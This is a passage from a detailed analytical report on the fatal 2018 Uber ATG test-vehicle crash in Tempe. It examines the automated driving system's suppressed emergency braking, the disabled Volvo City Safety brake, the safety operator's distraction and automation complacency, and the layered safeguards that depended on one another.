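The NTSB accepted part of the company's reasoning. It wrote that briefly suppressing a planned movement may be technically reasonable, since a system still in development will inevitably raise false alarms and miss objects. It objected to combining suppression with the rule against braking to mitigate a crash, which it said reduced the layers of protection around the test. Its formal finding covers only the second rule, which it said increased the risk of testing on public roads by ruling out emergency braking just when a crash had become unavoidable.

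Fear of false alarms can justify a pause to check a hazard, but it is a much poorer reason for what the ADS did next. If the hazard still appeared real after a one-second check, the system braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it braked gently, so its response was weakest in the most dangerous situations.

The NTSB gives no separate reason for the rule. One possible defence is that it filters out many imaginary hazards, because these often appear suddenly and close to the car, where they look unavoidable. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van looks the same to the software, and the NTSB's own examples of emergencies include a pedestrian who was hidden at first.

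Uber ATG also had options between full braking and none. It could have had the system sound the alert at the start of the one-second wait, though this would have gained little on Mill Avenue because the operator looked up at about that moment anyway. Templeton made a more useful suggestion, which was to alert the operator whenever the ADS detected a probable but uncertain obstacle, so that she would be ready before it became an emergency. The ADS's changing classification of Herzberg was a fair sign of such uncertainty.

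Templeton also argued that a well-designed car should seldom need emergency braking. A person who sees someone in the road ahead, and notices that the car is not slowing, brakes early and so can brake moderately. Hard braking is for hazards that appear suddenly or obstacles that the software has failed to identify correctly. The software had failed to identify Herzberg correctly, so the emergency rules were the last chance to correct its mistake.

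### After the crash

Uber ATG first shortened the action-suppression delay to less than a second, tested the effect, and then removed the delay. It also let the ADS brake to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, so that deceleration could reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

The company found that false alarms did not increase, which is encouraging because suppression was meant to prevent an increase. But this finding came from driving at no more than 25 mph. Under the new limits, a car at that speed can stop in about 11 metres, so the ADS can wait until an obstacle is roughly a second away before deciding whether to brake. At 45 mph, the car needs about 32 metres, so the ADS must decide about 1.6 seconds ahead, using sparser sensor data and a longer forecast. False alarms are probably more common at the higher speed, and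 a sudden stop is more dangerous for the driver behind.

The finding also does not isolate the effect of removing suppression, because better tracking alone would have reduced false alarms and may have offset some that the removal caused.

The company replayed the crash with its revised software, but the replay provides little evidence about the new emergency rules because the ADS braked so early that the car never got into an emergency.

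### Needless braking in newer vehicles

The danger that Uber ATG's engineers described is real. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. According to Claims Journal (2025), Zoox vehicles had braked unexpectedly, and the rear-end collisions that followed injured two motorcyclists.

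During its investigation, NHTSA asked Zoox for data on hard braking that the driving system had commanded, using thresholds that included the rate of deceleration. The investigation ended with a recall of 258 vehicles in March 2025. According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), the car might brake hard without warning when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Zoox had corrected the software across its driverless fleet by 7 November 2024.

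Uber ATG dealt with braking for imaginary hazards by holding back the brakes and leaving the decision to a person at the wheel. Zoox could not have done the same, because its cars have no one at the wheel. A driverless car has to distinguish real hazards from imaginary ones well enough to brake only for the real ones.

The danger of braking needlessly also depends on the traffic behind. Templeton proposed in 2018 that a self-driving car with an empty road behind it could brake hard even for an obstacle it was unsure about, because a needless stop would harm nobody. With a vehicle close behind, it would need to be surer before braking hard, and would otherwise brake more gently. Uber ATG's test cars already had the sensors for such a rule, but their braking limits, as the NTSB describes them, were the same whether or not anyone was following.

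## The disabled Volvo emergency brake

The SUV on Mill Avenue had a second emergency brake, City Safety, which Volvo fits to the XC90 as standard. Its sensors and software were separate from those of the ADS that had mislabelled Herzberg, and it was not programmed to wait a second before braking. But it switched off automatically whenever the operator engaged the ADS, so it did not act that night.

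### What City Safety could do

City Safety combines forward collision warning with automatic emergency braking (AEB). Volvo's *City Safety*, a page of the 2017 owner's manual, lists three steps: the car warns the driver of an imminent collision, helps with braking, and then brakes automatically. In the last step, the car brakes fully to avoid the collision or make the impact as slow as possible, according to the Volvo description quoted in Jalopnik's *Why Volvo's Auto-Braking System Might Have Kept The Self-Driving Uber Crash* (2018).

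The NTSB reports that City Safety could prevent a collision with a vehicle ahead if the difference in speed was no more than 31 mph. The version in the SUV also detected pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It could cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist if the car was travelling at no more than 43 mph (70 km/h). According to Volvo's safety factsheet for 2017 models, the car could avoid hitting a pedestrian at up to 28 mph (45 km/h), but from there to 43 mph it would only reduce the force of the collision.

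A camera and a radar behind the windscreen supplied the data. According to Volvo's *Detecting obstructions with City Safety*, which describes the same generation of the system in the S90 saloon, the software needed a clear view of the whole body and some contrast with the background to recognise a pedestrian. In the dark, the pedestrian also had to be in the path of the headlights. Volvo warned that the system could not detect a pedestrian carrying a large object, and it described a cyclist as an adult riding a bicycle, so a person pushing a bicycle did not fit well as either a pedestrian or a cyclist.

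Herzberg was wearing a dark coat, and the XC90's low beams were weak. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, rated the model's headlights poor (*Status Report*, 2018).

The SUV was also near the top of City Safety's speed range. It was travelling at 44.6 mph 2.5 seconds before the impact, 43.8 mph at 1.5 seconds and 43.2 mph at 1.2 seconds. By interpolation, it slowed to 70 km/h (43.5 mph) about 1.35 seconds before the impact, and only because of its planned turn. Volvo's *City Safety limitations* gives the limit as approximately 43 mph, so the real cut-off may have been slightly higher. Even so, an active City Safety would have been a doubtful backup for pedestrians on the 45 mph roads where Uber ATG tested.

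### Why it switched off

Volvo gave Uber ATG access to its driver-assistance functions so that they would turn off when the ADS took over and turn back on when a person was driving. The airbags and seat-belt pretensioners stayed active in both modes. Both companies told the NTSB that City Safety and the ADS were incompatible because of the radars and the brakes.

Uber ATG's radars, two of which faced forward, used the same frequencies as Volvo's. Signals from one radar can therefore register as echoes in the other and cause a false detection, or mask a weak echo from a real object. This interference might make an emergency brake stop the car unnecessarily or miss a pedestrian.

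Volvo had not designed the brake control module to choose between commands if City Safety and the ADS both sent one. The collision warning did not have this problem, because it could sound an alert without taking priority over the ADS. With the radar problem solved, Uber ATG could in principle have kept the warning on and left automatic braking off. The NTSB does not say whether the companies considered this.

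### Choosing between two brake commands

Engineers call the choice between competing commands arbitration. Any car with a separate system that can brake on its own needs an arbitration rule, and the simple rules all have drawbacks.

One rule for combining the two systems' commands is to follow whichever asks for harder braking. Either system can then brake for a hazard the other misses, but the car also brakes for both systems' false alarms, which would have worried Uber because it was already limiting its own system's braking. Harder braking can also be less safe, because steering and braking share the tyres' grip and sudden full braking can ruin a swerve that would have worked.

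Another rule is to follow the ADS as long as it has a valid plan. This lets the ADS swerve without interference from the backup brake, but it makes the backup useless when the plan is wrong. On Mill Avenue, the ADS planned to steer around Herzberg from 1.5 until 1.2 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulation of the crash, City Safety began braking at 1.4 seconds. This rule would have blocked that braking until the plan failed, and perhaps for the second of action suppression that followed.

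According to Volvo, City Safety always gives priority to the driver's actions, so it may react late or not at all while the driver is actively controlling the car. This makes sense for a person, who may have noticed something the sensors missed. But an ADS steers and accelerates all the time, so if the car had treated the ADS's commands as a driver's, the same rule might have kept City Safety from intervening at all.

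### Would it have prevented the crash?

Volvo's engineers used the SUV's recorded position and speed to simulate 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, each in a straight line at a constant pace, with different speeds and crossing angles based on the forward-facing video. City Safety detected her at 50 metres, when she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's field of view. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. With no reaction from the driver, the SUV missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

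In the 17 cases, the NTSB explains, the SUV slowed enough for Herzberg to walk out of its way. A rough calculation suggests this is realistic. At 1.4 seconds the SUV was about 26 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43.6 mph. If City Safety had cut its speed by 28 mph at the full 0.92 g and then stopped braking, the SUV would have reached that point about a second later than it did. At her estimated pace, she would have walked six more feet, just past the right-hand edge of the lane. Braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the SUV by only about 0.7 seconds, enough for her to walk four feet. So small differences in her pace or in the braking could determine whether the SUV hit her.

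Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of possibilities and did not weight them by likelihood, so avoiding the crash in 17 of them does not mean an 85 per cent chance of avoiding it. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors, which is a bigger weakness. Herzberg appears late in both forward-facing videos, and her shoes appear first in the dashboard video, whereas City Safety needed a view of her whole body. Volvo's camera may have produced a clearer picture. If it had not, and braking had begun 0.4 seconds later than in the simulation, the SUV would have hit her at about 15 mph. Her risk of death would still have been much lower than in the actual crash. Jalopnik cites figures, based on a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, that put a pedestrian's risk of death at 4 per cent at 15 mph and 45 per cent at 40 mph.

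The simulation left out any benefit from the warning. The operator was looking down 2.5 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about a second before it. If an alert at the 2.5-second mark had prompted her to brake fully within one second, which IIHS treats as a best-case reaction time, the SUV would have stopped about seven metres short of Herzberg. But the SUV was then travelling at 44.6 mph, and according to Volvo, City Safety gives no pedestrian warning above about 43 mph.

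Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, drove a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the speed of the crash, towards a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed, according to the NTSB, and IIHS reports that the system braked in the dark for a bicycle being walked. This is stronger evidence than Volvo's simulation because Thatcham did not make the car, and because real sensors had to detect a person with a bicycle at a speed where the manual does not make clear whether the brakes would work. The NTSB's final report does not give the number of runs or the impact speeds, so it is unclear how often the car avoided the dummy.

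The third piece of evidence comes from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars. Euro NCAP had last tested the XC90 before introducing pedestrian tests, so the NTSB used its results for a 2017 Volvo S90. In those tests, the S90 avoided walking and running adults at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph). When a child ran out from behind parked cars, it avoided the collision at speeds up to 25 mph and reduced the impact above that. The tests did not include anyone pushing a bicycle, and their top speed was about 6 mph below the SUV's. The results suggest that Volvo's stated limit of 28 mph for avoiding pedestrians was cautious, which may explain how the simulated SUV could lose more than 33 mph before its slowest impacts.

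Outside experts disagreed about how much Volvo's emergency brake would have helped. Jake Fisher, who directed car testing at the magazine Consumer Reports, told Jalopnik that an emergency brake would not necessarily have stopped the car in time at that speed, but would have made the impact less severe. David Zuby, the chief research officer at IIHS, said Volvo's system would have prevented or mitigated the crash. IIHS had tested an XC90 at 35 mph and found it very good at avoiding a pedestrian. The NTSB wrote that the system might have prevented the crash or at least mitigated it. On this evidence, a much slower impact seems likely, but whether the car could have avoided Herzberg entirely depends on how soon the camera could have recognised her.

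### Pedestrian braking at night

The darkness matters because many other cars' pedestrian autobrake systems have performed poorly at night. When IIHS introduced a night-time test in 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit, according to *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022).

Performance has improved since. *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection*, by the American motoring association AAA, reports that the systems tested avoided 60 per cent of night-time collisions in 2025, compared with none in 2019. Results varied widely among the four vehicles tested in 2025. A 2025 Toyota Camry avoided every collision, according to Carscoops. If each vehicle made the same number of runs, the other three together avoided slightly less than half of theirs. Dressing the dummy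 in high-visibility clothing helped some systems and stopped others from detecting it at all.

Records of real crashes suggest a smaller benefit than the best track results. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* found that pedestrian AEB reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 34 per cent on roads with limits of 30 to 35 mph, but not at all where the limit was 50 mph or more. At night it made no difference on unlit roads. On roads with artificial lighting the reduction was 33 per cent, according to a summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Mill Avenue had streetlights and a 45 mph limit, which falls between those speed bands. The averages include many crashes that no brake could have prevented, so they cannot show what would have happened to Herzberg, but they are a reason not to treat Volvo's 17 in 20 as typical.

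Results can also change with the test. IIHS's *2026 Volvo S90*, whose daytime rating covers the 2022 to 2026 models, reports that the car slowed by only 12 mph in a 25 mph test with a crossing child. In Euro NCAP's test, the 2017 S90 had avoided a running child at about 25 mph.

### Switching it back on

The NTSB accepted that Uber ATG had technical reasons for disabling City Safety but objected that the company had not replaced the lost protection. The ADS could not brake as hard as the Volvo system and would not brake hard to make a crash less severe, so in some respects the test car was worse at avoiding collisions than the standard model. The NTSB found that disabling City Safety without replacing it removed a layer of safety redundancy and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

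When Uber ATG resumed road tests in December 2018, the collision warning and AEB stayed on while the ADS was driving. The company had moved its own radars to a frequency that did not interfere with Volvo's, and Uber's radars still worked properly. It had also agreed with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority, though the NTSB does not publish those rules.

"Incompatible" was a fair description of the equipment as the two companies had set it up in March 2018, but both obstacles could be removed, and within nine months the companies had changed the set-up. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions that Uber ATG had planned some of its technical changes before the crash, but doesn't say whether this was one of them. Making the change before the crash would also have taken time, but Uber ATG could have delayed testing until the work was done or kept the cars to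 lower speeds.

The later tests show only that the two systems could run together at speeds up to 25 mph. At those speeds, Volvo's pedestrian braking works best and a wrong choice between two brake commands does the least harm.

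## The operator as backup

On Mill Avenue, the software's emergency rules left hard braking to the operator and Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off, so she was the last safeguard that could have stopped the car. While the ADS was driving, Uber ATG required her to watch the road and the ADS, take control in an emergency, keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal, and report unusual events on a dashboard tablet. The company said the hovering posture also helped operators stay alert. Its rules allowed four and a half hours of continuous driving before a compulsory break.

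### What the operator was doing

About 15 minutes before the drive, while the SUV was in Uber's garage, the cabin camera recorded the operator taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console. Streaming records that the police obtained show her account playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, which covers the whole time the SUV was on public roads. The show was the talent contest *The Voice*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed 'The Voice' just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

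The NTSB timed the operator's glances on the video. She spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the SUV was moving on public roads, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car travelling at 45 mph covers a third of a mile. It came on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where Herzberg would die 23 minutes later.

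In about the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of these looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The last one began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the ADS first detected Herzberg, and ended about 1 second before impact.

Tempe police reached a similar result from a different sample. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they counted 204 downward looks over 11.8 miles. The looks averaged two seconds and totalled 6 minutes 47 seconds, or 31 per cent of the nearly 22 minutes sampled. *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018) reports that police put the operator's last look up at 0.5 seconds before impact, compared with the NTSB's one second, and neither interval was long enough for her to brake.

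The operator told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet. But the tablet's data show that she had not used it since logging a disengagement about 19 minutes earlier, and that it had displayed nothing since then that needed a response. The human-factors expert Marc Green reports another explanation in *Death By Uber 4*, that she was in touch with Uber's base through a work messaging app. Her eyes were off the road, but the video alone cannot settle what she was looking at because the camera did not capture the phone's screen.

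### What an attentive person could have done

Four days after the crash, at 10 pm, Tempe police tested how far away a driver could have seen Herzberg. An officer of about her height, in similar dark clothes and holding a bicycle, stood at several points along her likely path while another officer drove the crashed SUV towards the site at 5 mph. The driver could see the person with the bicycle, just off the median kerb, when the SUV was 637 feet from the point of impact. At 45 mph a car takes 9.7 seconds to cover that distance. Judging by her pace, Herzberg stepped off the kerb about seven seconds before the impact, so the streetlights were probably bright enough for a driver to see her from her first step.

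But the officer at the wheel knew that somebody was standing there, and was approaching at a ninth of the SUV's speed. A person was therefore visible from 637 feet, but an unsuspecting driver would have noticed one only from closer. Other evidence supports the finding that the road was reasonably well lit. Phoenix New Times filmed the site at the same hour about a week after the crash, and its video showed more light on the road than Uber's. Experts at Wolf Technical Services examined Uber's footage and could not explain why it was so dark.

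The shape of the road also affected when an operator could be expected to notice Herzberg. When the ADS first detected her, nothing blocked the operator's view, but the SUV was finishing a curve and about to emerge from under a highway overpass. The NTSB cites research showing that drivers on a curve do not usually scan beyond their own lane, so even an attentive operator might have missed her at first. When the SUV reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact, Herzberg had just entered the left through lane, well within the area a driver normally scans.

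The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have waited 3.5 seconds from the ADS's first detection, or 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight, before braking fully and still have stopped. It rounds these figures to a window of 2 to 4 seconds.

The figures seem to rest on a small error. A footnote gives the time needed to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g as 2.1 seconds, and subtracting this from the time to impact gives almost exactly the published numbers:

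5.6 − 2.1 = 3.5 seconds

3.9 − 2.1 = 1.8 seconds

The time to impact, however, assumes a car that does not brake. A braking car covers its last stretch slowly and reaches the same point later, or never. The quantity to subtract is the stopping distance, about 70 feet from 44 mph. The rest of the distance, at the original speed of 64.5 feet per second, is the time available for noticing, deciding and moving a foot:

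from the first detection: (350 − 70) ÷ 64.5 ≈ 4.3 seconds

from the start of the straight: (243 − 70) ÷ 64.5 ≈ 2.7 seconds

The operator's window was therefore about 0.8 seconds longer at each end than the NTSB's. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, which would reduce the difference.

That difference matters because people supervising an automated car react more slowly than people driving. Green, in *Death By Uber 3*, describes a 2009 simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson in which another vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before entering the participant's lane. People driving the car themselves responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds.

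If the operator had noticed Herzberg as the SUV reached the straight and had taken 2.4 seconds to respond, she would have braked 1.5 seconds before the impact, with 28 metres left. At full braking force, the SUV would have stopped in 21 metres. By the NTSB's method, the same response would have come half a second too late. An operator with the slow reactions typical of someone supervising an automated car could therefore probably have stopped in time, but only by noticing Herzberg almost at once.

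Green doubts that an attentive operator would have avoided the crash. He argues that the police relied on data about ordinary drivers, that many such drivers would have hit Herzberg at night in so unexpected a place, and that someone supervising an automated car would have done worse. He concedes that the odds would have been better if the operator had been looking at the road. The NTSB's finding is also weaker than the claim he disputes, since it holds that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Even a late response could have reduced the severity. Full braking that began half a second too late to stop would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to about 25.

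### Automation complacency

The NTSB attributes the operator's behaviour to automation complacency, a decline in performance that occurs when a person does not monitor an automated system closely enough. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People become less likely to notice a failure as the system they are monitoring becomes more reliable.

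Green describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2020) that shows the effect with pedestrians. Participants supervised a simulated automated car that had to judge whether people walking beside the road would cross in front of it. In one set of trials, the car failed to respond to some of those who crossed, and participants stayed alert, braked quickly and avoided collisions. In another set, the car braked correctly for every pedestrian until the last trial, when it failed. Most participants hit that pedestrian because they had adjusted their attention to the car's apparent reliability.

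Interviews with drivers support the same conclusion. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with people who supervised Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which steers and brakes but needs constant oversight. They said its inconsistency kept them from relaxing even on familiar routes. One participant, who had monitored aircraft systems, was "always looking for it to make a mistake". These accounts show only how attentive the drivers believe they are.

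Attention also fades the longer a person keeps watch. Green cites a common estimate that this takes 25 to 30 minutes. In a simulator study by Missy Cummings, who has advised NHTSA on safety, drivers on a dull four-lane road began to lose attention after 20 minutes on average, and some after only eight.

Not all the evidence shows that supervising is worse than driving, however. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, note that simulator studies have found no major difference in how well supervisors and drivers perceive hazards. In one of these studies, Greenlee and colleagues asked participants to press a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Over the whole drive, supervisors did about as well as drivers. But the supervisors' performance declined more steeply, and over time they raised more false alarms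 and became worse at telling dangerous events from harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues tested drivers' evasive manoeuvres rather than button presses. In a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 drivers each travelled a 30 mph urban road by day and after dark. Sometimes they drove by hand, and sometimes they kept their hands off the wheel and supervised a car that steered itself and kept its speed. One hazard was a pedestrian who crossed from the far side of the road at 1.5 metres per second, with about 4 seconds to a collision. This is close to Herzberg's crossing, at an estimated 1.8 metres per second and with the SUV 3.9 seconds away when it reached the straight.

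Most participants reacted before a potential hazard became a real one when they were driving, but tended to wait until it had when they were supervising. They also noticed hazards later after dark, although their response times did not differ significantly between day and night. The researchers had told everyone that the car could not respond to hazards at all, so misplaced trust is unlikely to explain the late reactions. Not having to steer may be enough to slow a person's reactions, because the eyes no longer continually guide the hands as they do in ordinary driving.

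Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and others in which people reacted faster to unannounced automation failures with their hands on the wheel than off it. This casts doubt on the hovering posture, in which operators keep their hands close to the controls without using them.

### Seventy-three laps

By the time of the crash, the operator had supervised test cars in autonomous mode for 152 hours, according to the NTSB's operations report, and had completed the loop through Tempe 73 times. Those laps took about 42 hours, or 18 per cent of her driving time. Green argues that nobody could watch the same monotonous road attentively for 73 laps.

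Much of the research fits the operator's situation. She knew the route, the car did the driving, and serious trouble was rare. The crash came after 39 minutes on public roads and 19 minutes after she had last taken the wheel. In Cummings's study, the average driver had lost attention by about then.

The operator started the show at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the SUV reached a public road, so she cannot have started it because her attention faded during the drive. Her 26.5-second look came only about 15 minutes into the trip. If complacency was responsible, it had built up over earlier shifts.

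The ADS had also disengaged that same evening, and Uber's figures from a year earlier show test cars braking or jerking uncomfortably every few miles. Fu's experiment suggests that such faults should have kept the operator alert, but a rough ride is a different kind of failure from hitting a person. In 18 months, Uber ATG's cars had struck something only twice while testing in autonomous mode. Operators regularly encountered jaywalkers, and if the ADS or the operators had always handled them safely, she had little reason to expect a collision.

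Most of the experiments involve people who try to pay attention and gradually fail. Watching a television show is a decision, and the NTSB calls the long look on the first lap a clear example of deliberate distraction. But it also describes the operator's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. A study by Large and colleagues (2017), which Green cites, helps connect the two by showing that as people came to trust an automated car, they spent more time on other tasks and could become deeply absorbed in them. Complacency can therefore make a forbidden activity feel safe, even though the operator still chooses to do it.

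### A warning 0.2 seconds before impact

The ADS withheld braking for one second without alerting the operator, and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, when she had already looked up. She began to steer about a second after looking up, which is not unusually slow for someone who has just seen an emergency.

To stop in time, the operator had to be braking fully by about 1.2 seconds before impact. If she had responded in 0.9 seconds, as Merat and Jamson's drivers did, she would have needed an alert about 2.1 seconds before impact. If she had taken 2.4 seconds, as their supervisors did, she would have needed it about 3.6 seconds before. The actual alert gave her less than a quarter of the time the drivers took to respond.

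No warning about Herzberg reached the operator in time to be useful, but *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) counts Tempe among crashes in which drivers failed to stay attentive despite receiving warnings.

Researchers call an event like this a silent failure because the system makes a mistake without asking the person to take over. Much of the research on takeovers instead measures how people respond to a request and how much time it leaves them, the subject of the systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). Silent failures are harder because the person has to discover the problem alone. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how routine monitoring over long periods makes supervisors disengage, and how a rare hazard then requires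 intense effort when they must act quickly.

At 3.6 and 2.1 seconds before impact, the ADS did not predict a collision, so an alert triggered by a predicted collision could not have sounded. The system could still have displayed what it had detected and where it planned to go. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested that idea on 48 drivers in a simulator, by day or at night. A display projected onto the view ahead showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, or both, while a control group saw neither. In each of six failures, no alarm sounded, and the display left out the box around the hazard or drew the path straight through it.

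The displays appeared to improve takeovers by making people more aware of the situation. The boxes improved awareness most, while the planned path had the largest effect on trust. On Mill Avenue, such a display might have shown the operator that the SUV planned to drive on while a person walked towards its lane. Uber ATG's tablet showed only the route and the SUV's movement along it. But a windscreen display helps only someone who is looking through the windscreen, and the participants knew that researchers were watching them.

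### How Uber ATG thinned the backup

When the operator joined Uber ATG in June 2017, each test car still carried a second person, who logged unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 the company merged the two jobs, and she began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

Uber ATG told the NTSB that going from two operators to one allowed it to run more test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. According to FreightWaves' *Should Uber get out of Waymo's way*, the company claimed that the reduction affected only data-gathering and not safety. The second person's duties, as listed in the NTSB's operations report, suggest otherwise, because they included identifying abnormal driving by the car and calling out road signs, which require watching the road at least some of the time.

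A second operator would also have seen the phone. Uber ATG encouraged operators to report one another's violations, and few people would watch a television show for 40 minutes beside someone who might report them. This deterrent may have mattered more than having another person watch the road, since the second operator would also have had reasons to look down at a laptop and been just as liable to become complacent.

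The tablet gave the remaining operator a new reason to look away from the road. Uber ATG had limited the task to one or two touches while the car was moving. But whenever an operator took over, two icons appeared for ten seconds for her to mark the event as critical or not. They appeared just after something had gone wrong, when she most needed to watch the road. The NTSB concluded that the tablet simplified the monitoring task but that removing the second person increased the demands on the remaining operator.

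With one person in the car, the cabin-facing camera was supervisors' main way of seeing what operators were doing. Uber ATG could not document how often managers randomly checked the videos because it kept records only when a check found a violation. It acknowledged that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. The site had 16 supervisors for 254 operators.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Nine received more training and nine were fired, although Uber ATG classed phone use at the wheel as a critical violation that led to dismissal. It is unknown how common phone use was. The number of operators caught would understate the problem if the company reviewed only a few videos, while the share of reviewed videos showing violations would overstate it if reviews mainly followed complaints.

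The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber ATG had looked at this operator's video before the crash. Her supervisor did not mention watching any, and no colleague had reported her. She had received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

By the police count, the operator looked down about nine times a minute on the night of the crash, so a one-minute check of the video would probably have raised questions. Some of those looks could have been innocent glances at the tablet, and there is no published comparison with other operators. The published record also does not show whether she had behaved the same way on earlier shifts, which regular checks would have revealed before the crash.

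### The later safeguards for operators

When Uber ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. The person at the wheel only had to monitor the road and take over when necessary, while the person in the passenger seat used the tablet and also kept watch. The company also limited time at the wheel to four hours per shift, with a break at least every two hours, and expanded its training on distraction and emergency manoeuvres.

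The shorter shifts address fatigue, but the NTSB found no evidence that the operator was tired. They also would not have interrupted her drive, since she crashed after about 45 minutes, well within the new limit. Research on vigilance suggests that attention can fade long before two hours. Breaks every 20 or 30 minutes would match that research better but would reduce testing time.

The most important change was a new camera system that tracks the operator's eyes. If the operator looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and automatically sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The old checks depended on a manager deciding to look. Uber ATG described the system as a coaching tool.

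The NTSB's gaze data give a rough idea of what the system could have done on Mill Avenue. The report does not state the exact threshold, but with a three-second threshold the chime would have sounded for seven of the 23 looks in the last three minutes. If it had sounded during the final look, about 3 seconds before the impact, the operator would have had about 1.8 seconds to look up, find Herzberg and brake fully. The drivers in Merat and Jamson's study would have managed that, but the supervisors in the study would not have. With a four-second threshold she would have had only 0.8 seconds, too little for either group.

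The greater benefit would probably have come earlier in the trip. The 26.5-second look alone would have set off the chime and sent a report more than 23 minutes before the crash. An operator who knew that her supervisor was receiving such reports might never have started the show. The supervisor might not have responded during the shift, however, because the company used the reports for coaching.

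Any such threshold can miss short looks. Of the 23 looks before the crash, 16 lasted less than three seconds, and a person who learns the limit can stay under it while missing much of what happens on the road. A camera also measures where someone is looking, not what they are thinking about. The supervisors in the Leeds simulator had nothing else to do and knew their car would not brake for anyone, yet they tended to react late.

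Two operators and a camera can still fail in some of the same ways, because both people may grow used to a car that rarely makes serious mistakes. The NTSB concluded only that the second operator and real-time monitoring together "begin" to address the failures of oversight. Uber ATG was also still testing only at low speed, which gives a person far more time to notice a pedestrian than the operator had on Mill Avenue.

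## How each safeguard relied on the others

In March 2018, every safeguard around the test car was weaker than Uber ATG or the state could have made it, and each weakness was tolerable only if some other safeguard was working. The table lists these dependencies. "On record" means that Uber ATG described the dependency to investigators or Arizona wrote it into its rules. "Inferred" means that the company gave a different reason for its choice, or none, but the choice left a gap that something else had to fill.

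| Safeguard | What it was for | What its weakening took for granted | Its state that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS path prediction | Foreseeing who would enter the SUV's path | An operator who would spot jaywalkers (inferred) | Detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never predicted her crossing |
| ADS emergency response | Braking or steering hard when gradual changes came too late | An operator who would brake (on record) | Held back for one second, then planned a gentle slowdown |
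| Volvo's City Safety | Warning the driver and braking fully | The ADS's own braking, and the operator (inferred) | Off, as whenever the ADS drove |
| Operator | Watching the road and taking over | An ADS that would seldom need her (inferred) | Looking down until about one second before impact |
| Second operator | Logging events, with a view of the road and of the driver | One operator who could do both jobs with a tablet (on record) | Absent since the autumn of 2017 |
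| Supervisors' video checks | Catching operators who broke the rules | Colleagues who would report them first (on record) | Camera recording, nobody watching |
| Arizona's oversight | Examining a developer's plans before testing | A person in the car (on record) | No application required |

Five of the seven safeguards in the table relied on the operator. She in turn relied on the ADS, and the supervisors who could have noticed that she had stopped watching usually waited for a report.

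### The software and the operator

The NTSB describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber ATG's engineers could limit the car's automatic braking because the operator was there to brake. But that limit made safety in an emergency depend more on her attention, and she had less reason to pay attention the better the ADS drove the rest of the time.

On Mill Avenue, the one-second wait that the engineers had reserved for the operator began when the SUV was barely more than its stopping distance from Herzberg. For almost all of that second, it was too late to stop the car before it hit her, and even an alert operator could only have used the time to reduce the force of the impact.

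Some evidence fits poorly with the idea that a reliable car had lulled her. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022), a study of this crash, cites press reports that Uber's cars disengaged once every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash. Having to take back control that often should keep an operator alert. Yet on the night of the crash the ADS had driven for 19 minutes without a break, or roughly ten miles at the pace in the police sample. If disengagements came at random, averaging one every three miles, a stretch that long would occur only about one time in thirty.

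The loop may have been easier than the fleet's other routes, or the reported figure may include minor events. The operator may also have failed to take over when a more watchful one would have. Inattentive operators intervene less often, which makes a fleet's software look better in its intervention record than it is.

### The software and Volvo's brake

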